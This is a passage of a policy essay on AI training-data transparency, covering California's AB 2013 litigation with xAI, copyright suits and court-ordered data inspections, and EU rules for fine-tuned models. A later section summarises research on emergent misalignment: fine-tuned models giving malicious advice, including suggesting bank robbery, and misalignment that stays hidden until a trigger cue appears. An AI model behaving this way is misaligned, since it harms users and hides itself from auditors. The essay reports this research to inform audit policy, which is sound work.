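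xAI's better argument comes from *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law on social media. That law required platforms to explain how they moderated politically contested kinds of content, and the court thought this forced them to reveal their opinions. xAI sees the same problem in the questions about how its data serves the system's purpose and why it cleans the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology reply that the state supplies no wording, and that there is no controversy over why developers clean data.

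That reply is incomplete, because the general question of why a developer cleans its data covers both technical decisions and judgments about content. The nonprofit is right that much of what engineers call bias is technical, as when a model that predicts traffic was trained only on weekday commutes. But a developer that removes "misinformation" or "hate speech" from its data has to decide what counts, much as a platform does, and people disagree bitterly about those decisions.

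This objection would be much weaker against a question about whether the developer removed known abuse images, or instructions for making nerve agents, from its training data. Specific safety questions would also be more useful to an auditor than the broad question in AB 2013.

### The briefs for California

California has to show what the summaries are for. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports that xAI's opening brief says the state offered only "consumer curiosity" as its interest, which the lower court itself considered insufficient. California now argues that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where biases and limitations might come from.

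Among the supporting briefs, Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test because transparency laws help people make decisions as both consumers and citizens. Notably, the institute is devoted to free speech but sides with the state, reasoning that accurate facts about a commercial product serve the audience and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's own speech unduly.

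AI researchers come closest to making an argument based on safety. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief filed jointly by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and prominent researchers. They say that undisclosed training data can hide illegal material, leaked benchmarks, personal information and other problems, which "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone".

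They are right that testing outputs has limits, as the search of LAION-5B showed. But a general summary wouldn't reveal most of the problems that such testing misses either. A developer could truthfully describe a dataset as "publicly available images" whether it contained a thousand abuse images or none.

The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has the same problem. The group tells the court that AB 2013 is modest, requires only general facts and resembles an ingredient label. It also says that the summaries would help the public find out whether a model was trained on datasets known to contain abuse images. The summaries would do that only if developers named their datasets, which OpenAI does not do in its short document.

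Both sides compare training data to ingredients. xAI's lawyers did so at the hearing before Judge Bernal to explain the company's trade secrets, and the nonprofit says they can't reject the comparison when the subject is speech. Food law offers a compromise of sorts, since a label names the ingredients without giving the full recipe. For training data, that would mean naming the datasets but keeping the proportions and filtering rules private. AB 2013 can be read as requiring this, but the published summaries suggest that developers don't read it that way.

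### The appeal

xAI's reply brief, filed in September, argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source. If xAI had found an excellent archive that nobody else uses, its name alone would be valuable, and the first topic on California's list does ask for "sources or owners".

California answers that the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. If so, xAI could presumably describe the archive in general terms without naming it. This answer deals well with the takings claim but is bad for auditors, because each time the state defends AB 2013 by saying how little it requires, it makes it harder to require more later.

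The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI, citing Reuters, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the twelve topics are open-ended and the state's stated interest in informing consumers could justify almost any of them. A safety interest would set a more natural limit, since the state could demand only information relevant to a recognised danger.

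The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now, and the district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over. xAI, like other developers, still has to publish a summary.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the Ninth Circuit chose strict scrutiny and AB 2013 failed it. Hattingh thinks laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are better placed because the danger is greater and they exempt trade secrets. However, the exemption protects those laws mainly against a takings claim, and a company could still object to being made to speak at all.

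### Can a summary be useful without revealing secrets?

An auditor may learn very little from a training data summary vague enough to contain no trade secrets, but adding enough detail to make it useful strengthens xAI's claim that the state has taken its property.

The dilemma is real for some facts, such as a filter's thresholds or the name of an overlooked archive. A law that required developers to publish such facts would probably face a serious takings claim, at least for models already on sale.

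But the dilemma assumes that whatever helps an auditor also helps a rival, which is often untrue. An auditor would like to know:

- whether the developer compared its images with databases of known abuse material, and when;
- which published safety tests it searched for and removed;
- which edition of Common Crawl it used;
- whether it trained on outputs from an earlier model that later turned out to be misaligned.

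Most of these facts would be of little use to a competitor. A developer might still hesitate to disclose the third, which would help copyright plaintiffs, and the fourth, which would be embarrassing, but neither concern has much to do with trade secrets. AB 2013 could have required all four facts without making developers reveal anything close to a filtering rule or the proportions of a data mixture. Trade secret law would therefore have allowed more useful summaries than the ones AB 2013 requires.

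An auditor would still need access to the developer's records to check the answers.

### Would confidential filing solve the problem?

California could let developers file the sensitive details with an official who must keep them secret. Hattingh concedes that this might serve some of the public interest in training data and counts the point in xAI's favour.

Oregon's law on drug prices offers a partial model. As PYMNTS describes it, manufacturers report pricing and revenue data to the state for certain expensive drugs. The state may publish the reports, but it may disclose trade secrets only if it finds that the public interest requires disclosure. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law by two votes to one.

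Confidential filing would remove most of the takings problem because the information would stay secret. But *Monsanto* suggests that a guarantee of confidentiality creates an expectation that a later disclosure could violate. If California wants to be able to warn the public about a dangerous dataset, it should write that exception into the law from the start.

The speech problem is less settled. A report to a state agency is still a kind of compelled speech. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to decide what test applies to reporting requirements and whether companies in highly regulated industries can have reasonable expectations about their trade secrets. In June the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026).

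xAI's own position gives mixed signals about whether it would accept confidential filing. In its appeal, it tries to set the Oregon decision aside by arguing that reporting to the government is different from disclosing to the public. That implies that a confidential report would be less objectionable. But xAI (2026) also filed a brief in the Supreme Court attacking the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Oregon, even though Oregon's law gives trade secrets some protection. This doesn't prove that xAI would refuse to show its data to an official bound to secrecy. Oregon can still publish secrets in some cases, and xAI had good reason to attack the decision anyway, since Judge Bernal had just relied on it.

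California would also need someone to read the filings. Shen and colleagues find little AI expertise in the state government, and AB 2013 creates no office to supply it. If the filings went to the attorney general, developers would probably write them with enforcement in mind, because that office enforces the state's consumer protection law against them. Independent auditors could see the filings only if the legislature also allowed the state to share them with outsiders under the same duty of secrecy.

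## Copyright lawsuits: published data as evidence, and inspection by court order

Copyright suits have forced several developers to show their training data to outsiders, which no disclosure law has yet done. They also test the liability motive, the fear that information will be used as evidence against the developer. Some developers were sued because of what they published, and developers published less afterwards, as we would expect if that fear is reasonable. But the lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the growing secrecy.

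### How research papers became evidence

In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser released Books3, the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, included it in a free training dataset called the Pile and said openly where the books came from. In February 2023 Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed Books3 as a source and gave the proportions of the data mixture, including 4.5% for books.

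Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta that July. Their complaint required little investigation, because Meta's paper named Books3 and EleutherAI's paper explained where it came from.

OpenAI had revealed less. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 mentioned "two internet-based books corpora" and gave their sizes. Authors who sued in 2023 estimated that the larger one held about 294,000 titles and argued that only pirate libraries offered so many. In a sworn statement, *Nick Ryder affidavit*, OpenAI employee Ryder (2024) says the company used the two collections for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but, to his knowledge, for no later GPT model. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that models up to GPT-3.5 had trained on books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library.

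The 2024 complaint against Anthropic even quoted a safety paper as evidence. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the company's researchers wrote that "internet books" made up 32% of their language data. A lawyer who read these complaints could reasonably advise a developer to publish nothing about its training data sources.

Books3 disappeared from its main host in 2023 after complaints from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The removal did not affect models that had already been trained on it. *The Atlantic* soon published a search tool that let authors check whether their books were in the collection, which was possible only because the collection had been public.

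### What the lawsuit revealed about Anthropic's books

The lawsuit revealed where the "internet books" in Anthropic's paper came from, which the paper had left out. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including Books3, at least five million copies from LibGen and at least two million from another pirate library. The company had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

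According to Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Alsup ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). Courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so damages for the same books could in theory have exceeded $70 billion.

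Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic was liable for how it got the books, not for training on them. Developers that pirated their data therefore risk much more by listing their sources honestly than developers that paid for it. Those that paid still face some risk, because courts disagree about fair use. In 2025 a Delaware court rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defence for training a legal search tool on a competitor's material.

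### Did the lawsuits make developers more secretive?

Meta released Llama 2 eleven days after Kadrey sued. The Llama 2 paper described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reports that Meta said it withheld the mixture "for competitive reasons", while the plaintiffs alleged that it wanted to avoid scrutiny from the people whose work it had copied.

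Eleven days is a short time to change a policy, and the paper was probably almost finished when the suit was filed, so the timing is less damning than it looks. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had also made rivals' methods far more valuable. In March 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld all details of the training data, citing competition and safety. At that point, no author had sued over books, though programmers and artists had sued over code and images.

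OpenAI also says that it removed its two book datasets in July 2022, a year before the first suit over them. The suits therefore could not have caused the removal, but fear of being sued could have. In October 2025 a judge ordered the company to hand over Slack messages and emails about, among other things, deleting the LibGen material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The judge rejected most of OpenAI's claims that the documents were confidential legal advice. The messages might establish why OpenAI removed the datasets, but their contents do not seem to be public.

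The most direct evidence comes from Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI. She wrote in 2025 that the lawsuits had hardly changed where developers get their data but had sharply reduced what they reveal about it. Researchers at some companies had told her that lawsuits were the reason they could not publish work on data. The researchers are anonymous, and EleutherAI has a stake in the question because it distributed Books3. Still, her account is evidence about causes, which dates alone can't provide. Most likely, competition first led developers to disclose less, and lawsuits then made that much harder to reverse.

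### How a court-ordered inspection works

Representatives of authors suing OpenAI in California were the first outsiders to see the company's training data. They could view it only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, Futurism reported in September 2024. A magistrate judge adopted the terms, which included a computer with no connection to the internet or other networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

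The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They agreed a protocol with OpenAI on 4 October 2024 and began inspecting its data that month. Microsoft's terms are public, in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025). They cover data for training OpenAI's models after the pretraining stage, and they work as follows:

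1. **Who may look.** The publishers name each visitor at least five business days ahead. Visitors must qualify under the protective order, which is the court's set of rules for confidential material, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They show photo identification and sign a log each day. The data is for "attorneys' eyes only", a label that normally excludes the newspapers' own staff.
2. **The machine.** Microsoft puts the data on a secured laptop with search tools. Visitors can ask for other software a week ahead, and Microsoft may not refuse unreasonably. Searches can run overnight if the publishers give notice.
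3. **Notes.** Visitors may not bring phones, cameras or drives. They take notes on a separate computer and may record statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy the data. Microsoft may watch from outside the room, only to check for copying.
4. **Taking text away.** Visitors save the excerpts they want in a folder called "Print Request". Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides.

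A safety auditor could work under nearly the same rules. An auditor searching for leaked test questions would need to take away only the number of matches and perhaps a few excerpts, not details of the data mixture or filtering rules. The main weakness is that the developer runs the machine and approves the software. If the developer could see which planted phrase an auditor was searching for, it might remove the phrase before the next visit.

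Some courts go further. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes a case in which a judge ordered an AI developer to hand over training data and told the parties to file under seal a plan to protect it from hackers.

### What the inspection cost

In a joint letter of November 2024, the publishers and OpenAI gave very different accounts of the first weeks of the inspection. The publishers said their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on it and had found millions of their works. They also complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI had shut down searches.

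OpenAI replied that it had organised hundreds of terabytes of data for the publishers and built a powerful machine to search it. It blamed the disruptions on badly written searches that overwhelmed the file system. It also said that the data had been available since June, under a protocol much like the one the publishers accepted in October, and that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly.

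On 14 November 2024, the publishers lost their programs and search results on one of the machines. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reports their claim that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased a week's worth of results. The recovered files lacked their original names and folder structure, so the publishers could not use them to show where the models' training had drawn on their articles. The publishers had spent more than 150 hours gathering the evidence, according to Cen and colleagues.

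OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that a change the Times requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only needed to rerun its searches. Neither account suggests sabotage, but auditors who work on a developer's computers should still insist on a backup that the developer can't alter.

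The larger dispute was about who should search. The publishers wanted OpenAI to identify and admit which of their articles it had used. OpenAI objected that, with nearly 20 million works at issue, this amounted to almost 500 million separate requests. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the publishers' web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues note that this method can miss paraphrases, short quotations, and articles republished on other sites.

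In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. OpenAI had told the judge in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. The publishers allege that the company had already searched for their content, including in an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and that an employee admitted this under questioning in April 2026. The public version of the motion blacks out much of the supporting testimony.

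OpenAI says the publishers are trying to "rewrite history" and defends the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it spent on the process, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It had earlier told the court that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers wanted. The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

OpenAI's resistance fits the liability motive better than the competitive one. It let experts bound by confidentiality search the data, which is what a rival would most want, but resisted admitting which articles the data contained. A rival would gain nothing from that admission. The burden of answering was also a legitimate objection, but a much weaker one if the publishers are right about the earlier searches.

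Privacy protections can also make an inspection useless. In December 2025 OpenAI handed over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which the publishers wanted as evidence of what the model produces. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the data "unusable". An auditor who accepts redaction should agree beforehand on what the tool will remove and test the tool on a sample.

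By March 2026 the two sides had taken more than 180 depositions and expected to file 35 to 40 expert reports, according to their *Extension Letter Mar 18 2026* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on fair use in November. The publishers' 2024 request covered models from GPT-1 to GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6. A safety audit that took this long would finish too late to help decide whether to release a model.

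### Meta's nine magazine issues

In September 2026 a California judge questioned Meta's disclosure that it had used nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, for training. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge did not find that Meta had lied, and a poor search could also produce a figure that low.

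Meta's conduct in Kadrey's suit gives some reason for the doubt. In April 2025 the company produced logs of an employee's 2022 downloads from LibGen, after its witnesses had denied that any existed. The plaintiffs learned of a database showing internal approvals for pirated sources only through a link in a document they had received. The court ordered Meta to search the database that November.

So an auditor should be cautious about any answer a developer compiles by searching its own records. Nobody could have judged whether nine was plausible without some outside idea of how many magazines Meta might have used. A safety auditor who asks how many virology papers got past a filter has the same problem, and needs either to run the search themselves or to test the developer's search on documents known to be in the data.

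### Why lawsuits rarely help safety auditors

The publishers' experts got access to OpenAI's data despite trade secrecy, although secrecy may have protected the mixture. Cen and colleagues report that OpenAI withheld the composition of its data on commercial grounds and that Meta did not have to produce the proportions of its data. Both results are consistent with the view that an outsider can check a great deal without learning the facts a rival most wants.

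But courts often refuse access to other kinds of software. Defendants have repeatedly sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, and courts declined to order its disclosure in 21 of the 24 cases that Cen and colleagues examined. Judges often accepted studies by the developer and descriptions of the method as sufficient. The history of a similar program, FST, suggests that this was a mistake. When a court allowed access to FST's code, an audit found that the program left out certain genetic data. The documentation did not disclose this omission, which was later found to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

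Lawsuits can also uncover facts that bear much more directly on safety. In Idaho, disabled people challenged a tool that set their Medicaid budgets. The court ordered full access, including the training data, and the case established that the state had never tested the tool for accuracy or bias.

Cen and colleagues describe a trap that they call the "privatization of proof". A plaintiff has to justify a request for evidence, but the facts that would justify it are in the developer's files. They propose a three-step test for judges:

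1. Would more access help? The request fails if the plaintiff can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. Is the request proportionate? The court divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the developer. The result must be at least as high as the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the facts behind the claim.
3. Can the developer offer something safer that works equally well, such as a search tool in place of a copy?

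Cen and colleagues give the example of a publisher that asks to search a developer's training text. They think the risk seems low because the text is equivalent to about a billion books, whereas a request for a full copy would probably fail. Their reasoning also supports restricted searches for auditors. The second step would be hard to apply, though, because they measure benefit by what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access elsewhere, and the cost of rebuilding a dataset is a poor measure of its value as evidence.

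A safety auditor would fail this test at the first step, which requires a legal claim. The Times could inspect the data because it alleges that OpenAI infringed its copyrights. An auditor who suspects that a model learned to hide its aims has usually suffered no injury and has nobody to sue. The auditor also cannot use the publishers' findings, because their experts are not allowed to share what they saw.

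### Could developers list every work?

Some legislators want to let copyright holders find out, without suing, whether developers trained on their work. California's AB 412, which the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they used in training and respond to owners who ask about their own works. The bill would go well beyond existing law. Kochetkov examined forty laws, rulings and policy documents from several jurisdictions and found none that gives authors a general right to be credited when a developer trains on their work.

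The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that nobody could compile such a list. Copyright arises automatically, most web pages are not registered, and no database connects every text to its owner. Small developers would also find the work much harder to afford than Google would.

The objection is convincing against a complete list of works and owners. It is much weaker against a duty to answer questions about particular works, because the owner supplies the text and the developer only has to look for it. OpenAI agreed to do roughly that for the publishers' articles. The search will miss some copies, and a false "no" could mislead an author, so the developer should explain how it searched.

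Such a law would help auditors indirectly, because a developer that built an index to answer novelists could also use it to look for leaked safety tests or the text of a suspect website. But the law would also produce large amounts of evidence for copyright suits, and a developer facing more suits might become even more guarded with everyone else.

### Should audit findings be barred from copyright suits?

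Legislators could instead make it safer for developers to cooperate with safety auditors by barring copyright plaintiffs from using an auditor's findings as evidence or demanding the auditor's notes. The United States has a similar rule for air crashes. Plaintiffs suing for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, though they can use its investigators' factual reports.

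For AI, a bar on using audit findings as evidence would have to cover facts as well as conclusions, because developers mainly fear a finding such as "we found LibGen in the data". Such findings would also have to stay confidential. If the auditor published one, a plaintiff could not quote it in court but would know exactly which records to demand. An American bar would also not bind a court in Germany.

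Rightsholders have a strong case against immunity. Authors usually can't find out whether a developer copied their work, and the Anthropic settlement shows how much that information can be worth to them. Under immunity, an auditor might learn that a developer had pirated a novelist's books and be forbidden to tell her. The public would get safer models partly at her expense and without her consent. A developer might also include its most embarrassing documents in an audit just to claim they are protected.

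A narrow rule would answer most of these objections. It could protect only what the auditor writes and leave the developer's own data, emails and download logs open to court orders, as they are now. The novelist would then be no worse off than if the audit had never happened. The developer could still be sued, but letting the auditor in would add little to that risk.

If an audit finds pirated books and the developer knowingly keeps them, its infringement could become wilful, which could raise damages to fifty times what Anthropic paid per book. Developers would want immunity to cover that knowledge too. Rightsholders could fairly answer that a company that learns it has pirated books should delete them, and should lose its protection if it doesn't.

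## Fine-tuned models: missing information at each step of the supply chain

Most of the developers that authors and publishers have sued trained their models from scratch. Many more companies fine-tune a finished model, training it further on their own data, often just a few thousand examples. These companies usually have a stronger claim to secrecy than OpenAI or Meta, and they often couldn't fully answer an auditor's questions even if they wanted to.

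### What a fine-tuner has to lose

Suppose a start-up pays doctors €100 an hour to write 6,000 model answers to patients' questions, at half an hour each. The dataset costs €300,000 and is small enough to email. A rival that obtained it could produce a close copy of the product within days. The start-up may own little else of value, because it rents its base model from another company. A large developer whose list of sources leaked would still have its staff, computers and users.

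Fine-tuners therefore have a strong competitive motive to keep their training data secret. But many train through a developer's online service, so they have already uploaded that data to another AI company and rely on a contract to protect it. A start-up that accepts those terms from a potential competitor has no obvious reason to refuse them from an auditor.

Customers' records are harder for an AI vendor to share because the secrets in them belong to the customers. In *Customer data for AI use*, Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives a vendor twenty years of equipment failure records. The vendor can remove names and serial numbers, but the records may still show which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a breakdown. If the contract allows the vendor to use the records only for training, the vendor needs the manufacturer's permission to show them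 to an auditor.

Other fine-tuners save money by having a larger model write their training examples. An auditor would want to know which model wrote them, since models can pass on hidden traits through such data. But leading developers' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, so the answer might prove that the fine-tuner broke a contract. An auditor's promise of confidentiality does little to remove the fine-tuner's fear of exposure.

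Sometimes a fine-tuner doesn't know the answer to an auditor's question. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data among the details OpenAI has not disclosed about its GPT-5.6 models. A company that fine-tunes one of these models can't tell an auditor whether a published safety test leaked into the model's pretraining data.

### How 6,000 examples can change a model

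In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the dataset presented the insecure code as educational.

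The educational version should worry auditors because it differed from the harmful dataset only in the requests. An auditor who scanned the answers for flawed code could not have told which dataset was harmful.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each subject had 6,000 questions. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

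Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers. Their grader rewarded inaccurate advice. The questions in such a dataset may look harmless, so an auditor would also need to see the grading instructions.

The danger is easy to overstate because most of these datasets were synthetic and deliberately bad. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. About 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Position* (2026) also found that training on odd but harmless preferences produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, so a low rate of such answers doesn't prove that the data was malicious.

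Adding good data to a fine-tuning set can hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10% to 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The models then gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but they did when a prompt contained cues related to the training data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model fine-tuned on medical data gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time when the prompt included a trigger, and never without it.

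Auditors who only prompt these models could easily approve them. But a fine-tuning dataset is small enough for a person to read. A doctor who spent two minutes on each answer could check 6,000 answers in 200 hours.

A written description of the training data would be a poor substitute for the data itself. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that removing a fifth of the bad examples could lower the rate of misalignment by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Even an honest count of the remaining bad examples would therefore reveal little about the model. Reading the examples doesn't establish how misaligned the model is either, but it does suggest which subjects and phrases to test.

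### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For many language models, a rough formula gives the number of arithmetic operations in training:

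computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For example, training a base model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 medical answers of 500 tokens each, read three times | 9 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | Less than a millionth | No |
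| Long further training on medical and scientific text | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes |

The start-up with 6,000 answers would need more than 3 billion answers of that length to exceed the threshold. A company that did exceed it would have to publish a summary and write documentation, but only about the data it had added.

A fine-tuner that can't know or estimate how much computation the developer used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. If the developer had secretly used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the fixed threshold would be a thirtieth of the true one. The developer's secrecy would then make its customers more likely to become providers, though hardly any customer uses enough computation to reach either threshold.

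The European Commission concedes that few modifications meet the test today. In its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, it defends the high threshold as a way to let most companies adapt models without excessive paperwork. The threshold is sensible for copyright, since a modification above it probably used a lot of other people's work. But it is a bad proxy for safety, because the amount of computation is almost no help in judging whether 6,000 answers contain dangerous advice. The guidelines aren't binding, and the underlying test of a "significant change" could in principle cover fine-tuning on a small dataset, but the Commission gives fine-tuners little reason to expect this.

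Nobody is clearly responsible for documenting a modification below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that the duty stays with the original provider, except perhaps when the fine-tuner sells the model under its own name. Yet the Act doesn't require fine-tuners to tell the original provider what they did. Orrick recommends contracts that require fine-tuners to report their modifications and allow the provider to audit them. Such contracts would inform the base model's developer, but not an independent auditor. An open-source developer could also lose its exemptions under the Act if the contract restricted what users may do with the model.

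### What developers owe the companies that build on their models

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The European Commission lists what the documentation should contain, including the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it. A medical start-up could therefore learn more than the public does about the data used to train its base model. But the article also allows providers to protect trade secrets.

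The Commission says providers must supply this documentation proactively. On its *EU AI Act* help page, OpenAI instead invites European customers to request it through a form. Neither an auditor nor a hospital that only uses the finished chatbot is entitled to the documentation under this article.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have this duty unless their models pose systemic risk. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that publishing the weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes a model transparent. The European Commission says open developers must still publish a summary of their training data because an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about it. A start-up that builds on an open model can inspect its weights but may know less about its training data than a start-up that rents a closed model.

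### California's rule on modifications

California's AB 2013 has no computation threshold. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning". Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) confirms that this covers fine-tuning a model that someone else made. The start-up with 6,000 answers could therefore have to report on all twelve topics under California law even if EU law requires no summary from it.

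The law requires documentation of the data "used by the developer" to train the system. A fine-tuner can reasonably read this as covering only its own dataset, which would leave the base model's developer to document the base model's data. The law also mentions the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could be read more strictly to include the base model's data, but a start-up can't describe that data if it has never seen it.

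Perkins Coie, another law firm, calls the lack of a trade secret exemption unusual. The omission may hurt fine-tuners more than xAI. A list of sources reveals little when a company trains on most of the public web, but a start-up with a single source might have to name the clinic that supplied its records, and a rival could then approach the same clinic. The clinic's name is the kind of specific secret that xAI failed to show the court.

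AB 2013 applies only to systems for members of the public, a term that excludes a hospital's medical staff. A chatbot that only the hospital's doctors use is therefore exempt, but the law covers the same chatbot if the hospital offers it to patients on its website. An auditor may care about both, since a doctor in a hurry can also follow bad advice.

### Does GPT-5.6 Luna's summary cover GPT-5.6 Sol?

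Responsibility can be unclear even when one company makes every version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces a family of three models, Sol (the flagship), Terra and Luna. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) assesses a public summary for Luna, but in August the lab could find none for Sol or Terra.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on public summaries, one document may cover several models if their summaries would be identical, but it must clearly name each model. The AI Accountability Lab raised the possibility that Sol is a version of Luna. That would be surprising, because developers more often derive a cheap model from a flagship than the reverse.

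Another possible explanation is that Sol came from the same pretraining run as GPT-5.5, while Luna came from a new one. The Commission's guidelines count everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and OpenAI states that its summary for GPT-5.5 also covers later releases in that model's lifecycle. The older summary might therefore already cover Sol, and Luna might have needed its own. This is speculation, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have settled the question publicly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describe the data for Sol and Luna in one general paragraph, which is compatible with either explanation.

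The uncertainty matters to anyone who audits a product built on Sol. The GPT-5.5 summary lists GPT-5.4 as one source of synthetic data. If that summary also covers Sol, the auditor can look for traits that GPT-5.4 might have passed on. Otherwise, the auditor has no named model to start from. OpenAI could resolve this with one sentence stating whether the summary covers Sol. Rivals might learn from it whether Sol reuses an older pretraining run, which has some value, but the Commission already requires providers to name the models that a summary covers.

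### A medical chatbot from developer to hospital

A hypothetical start-up in Lyon makes a chatbot for skin conditions by fine-tuning a closed model on 6,000 examples through the developer's online service. A clinic's records supply 4,000 of the examples, and another company's model wrote the other 2,000. A hospital offers the chatbot to patients on its website. An auditor wants to know whether the training data contained advice that could lead to dangerous answers.

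| Step | What the auditor could learn | What blocks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's developer | What the public summary contains, and how the base model answers prompts | Trade secrets in the filters and mixture, and no duty to answer an independent auditor |
| Start-up | With its consent, all 6,000 examples and who or what wrote them | Its own trade secret, its contract with the clinic, patients' privacy rights, and fear of a claim over the 2,000 generated answers |
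| Hospital | The instructions it gives the chatbot, complaints, and redacted conversations | Patient confidentiality, and the fact that it never received the training data |

The documentation the start-up receives under Article 53(1)(b) might help with the first step, unless the developer's terms forbid sharing it. The auditor would learn most from the start-up itself. A confidentiality agreement would address most of the start-up's concern about rivals, and the clinic could consent to the audit if the start-up first removed anything that identifies patients. If the start-up refused even with a confidentiality agreement, the 2,000 generated answers would be the most likely reason.

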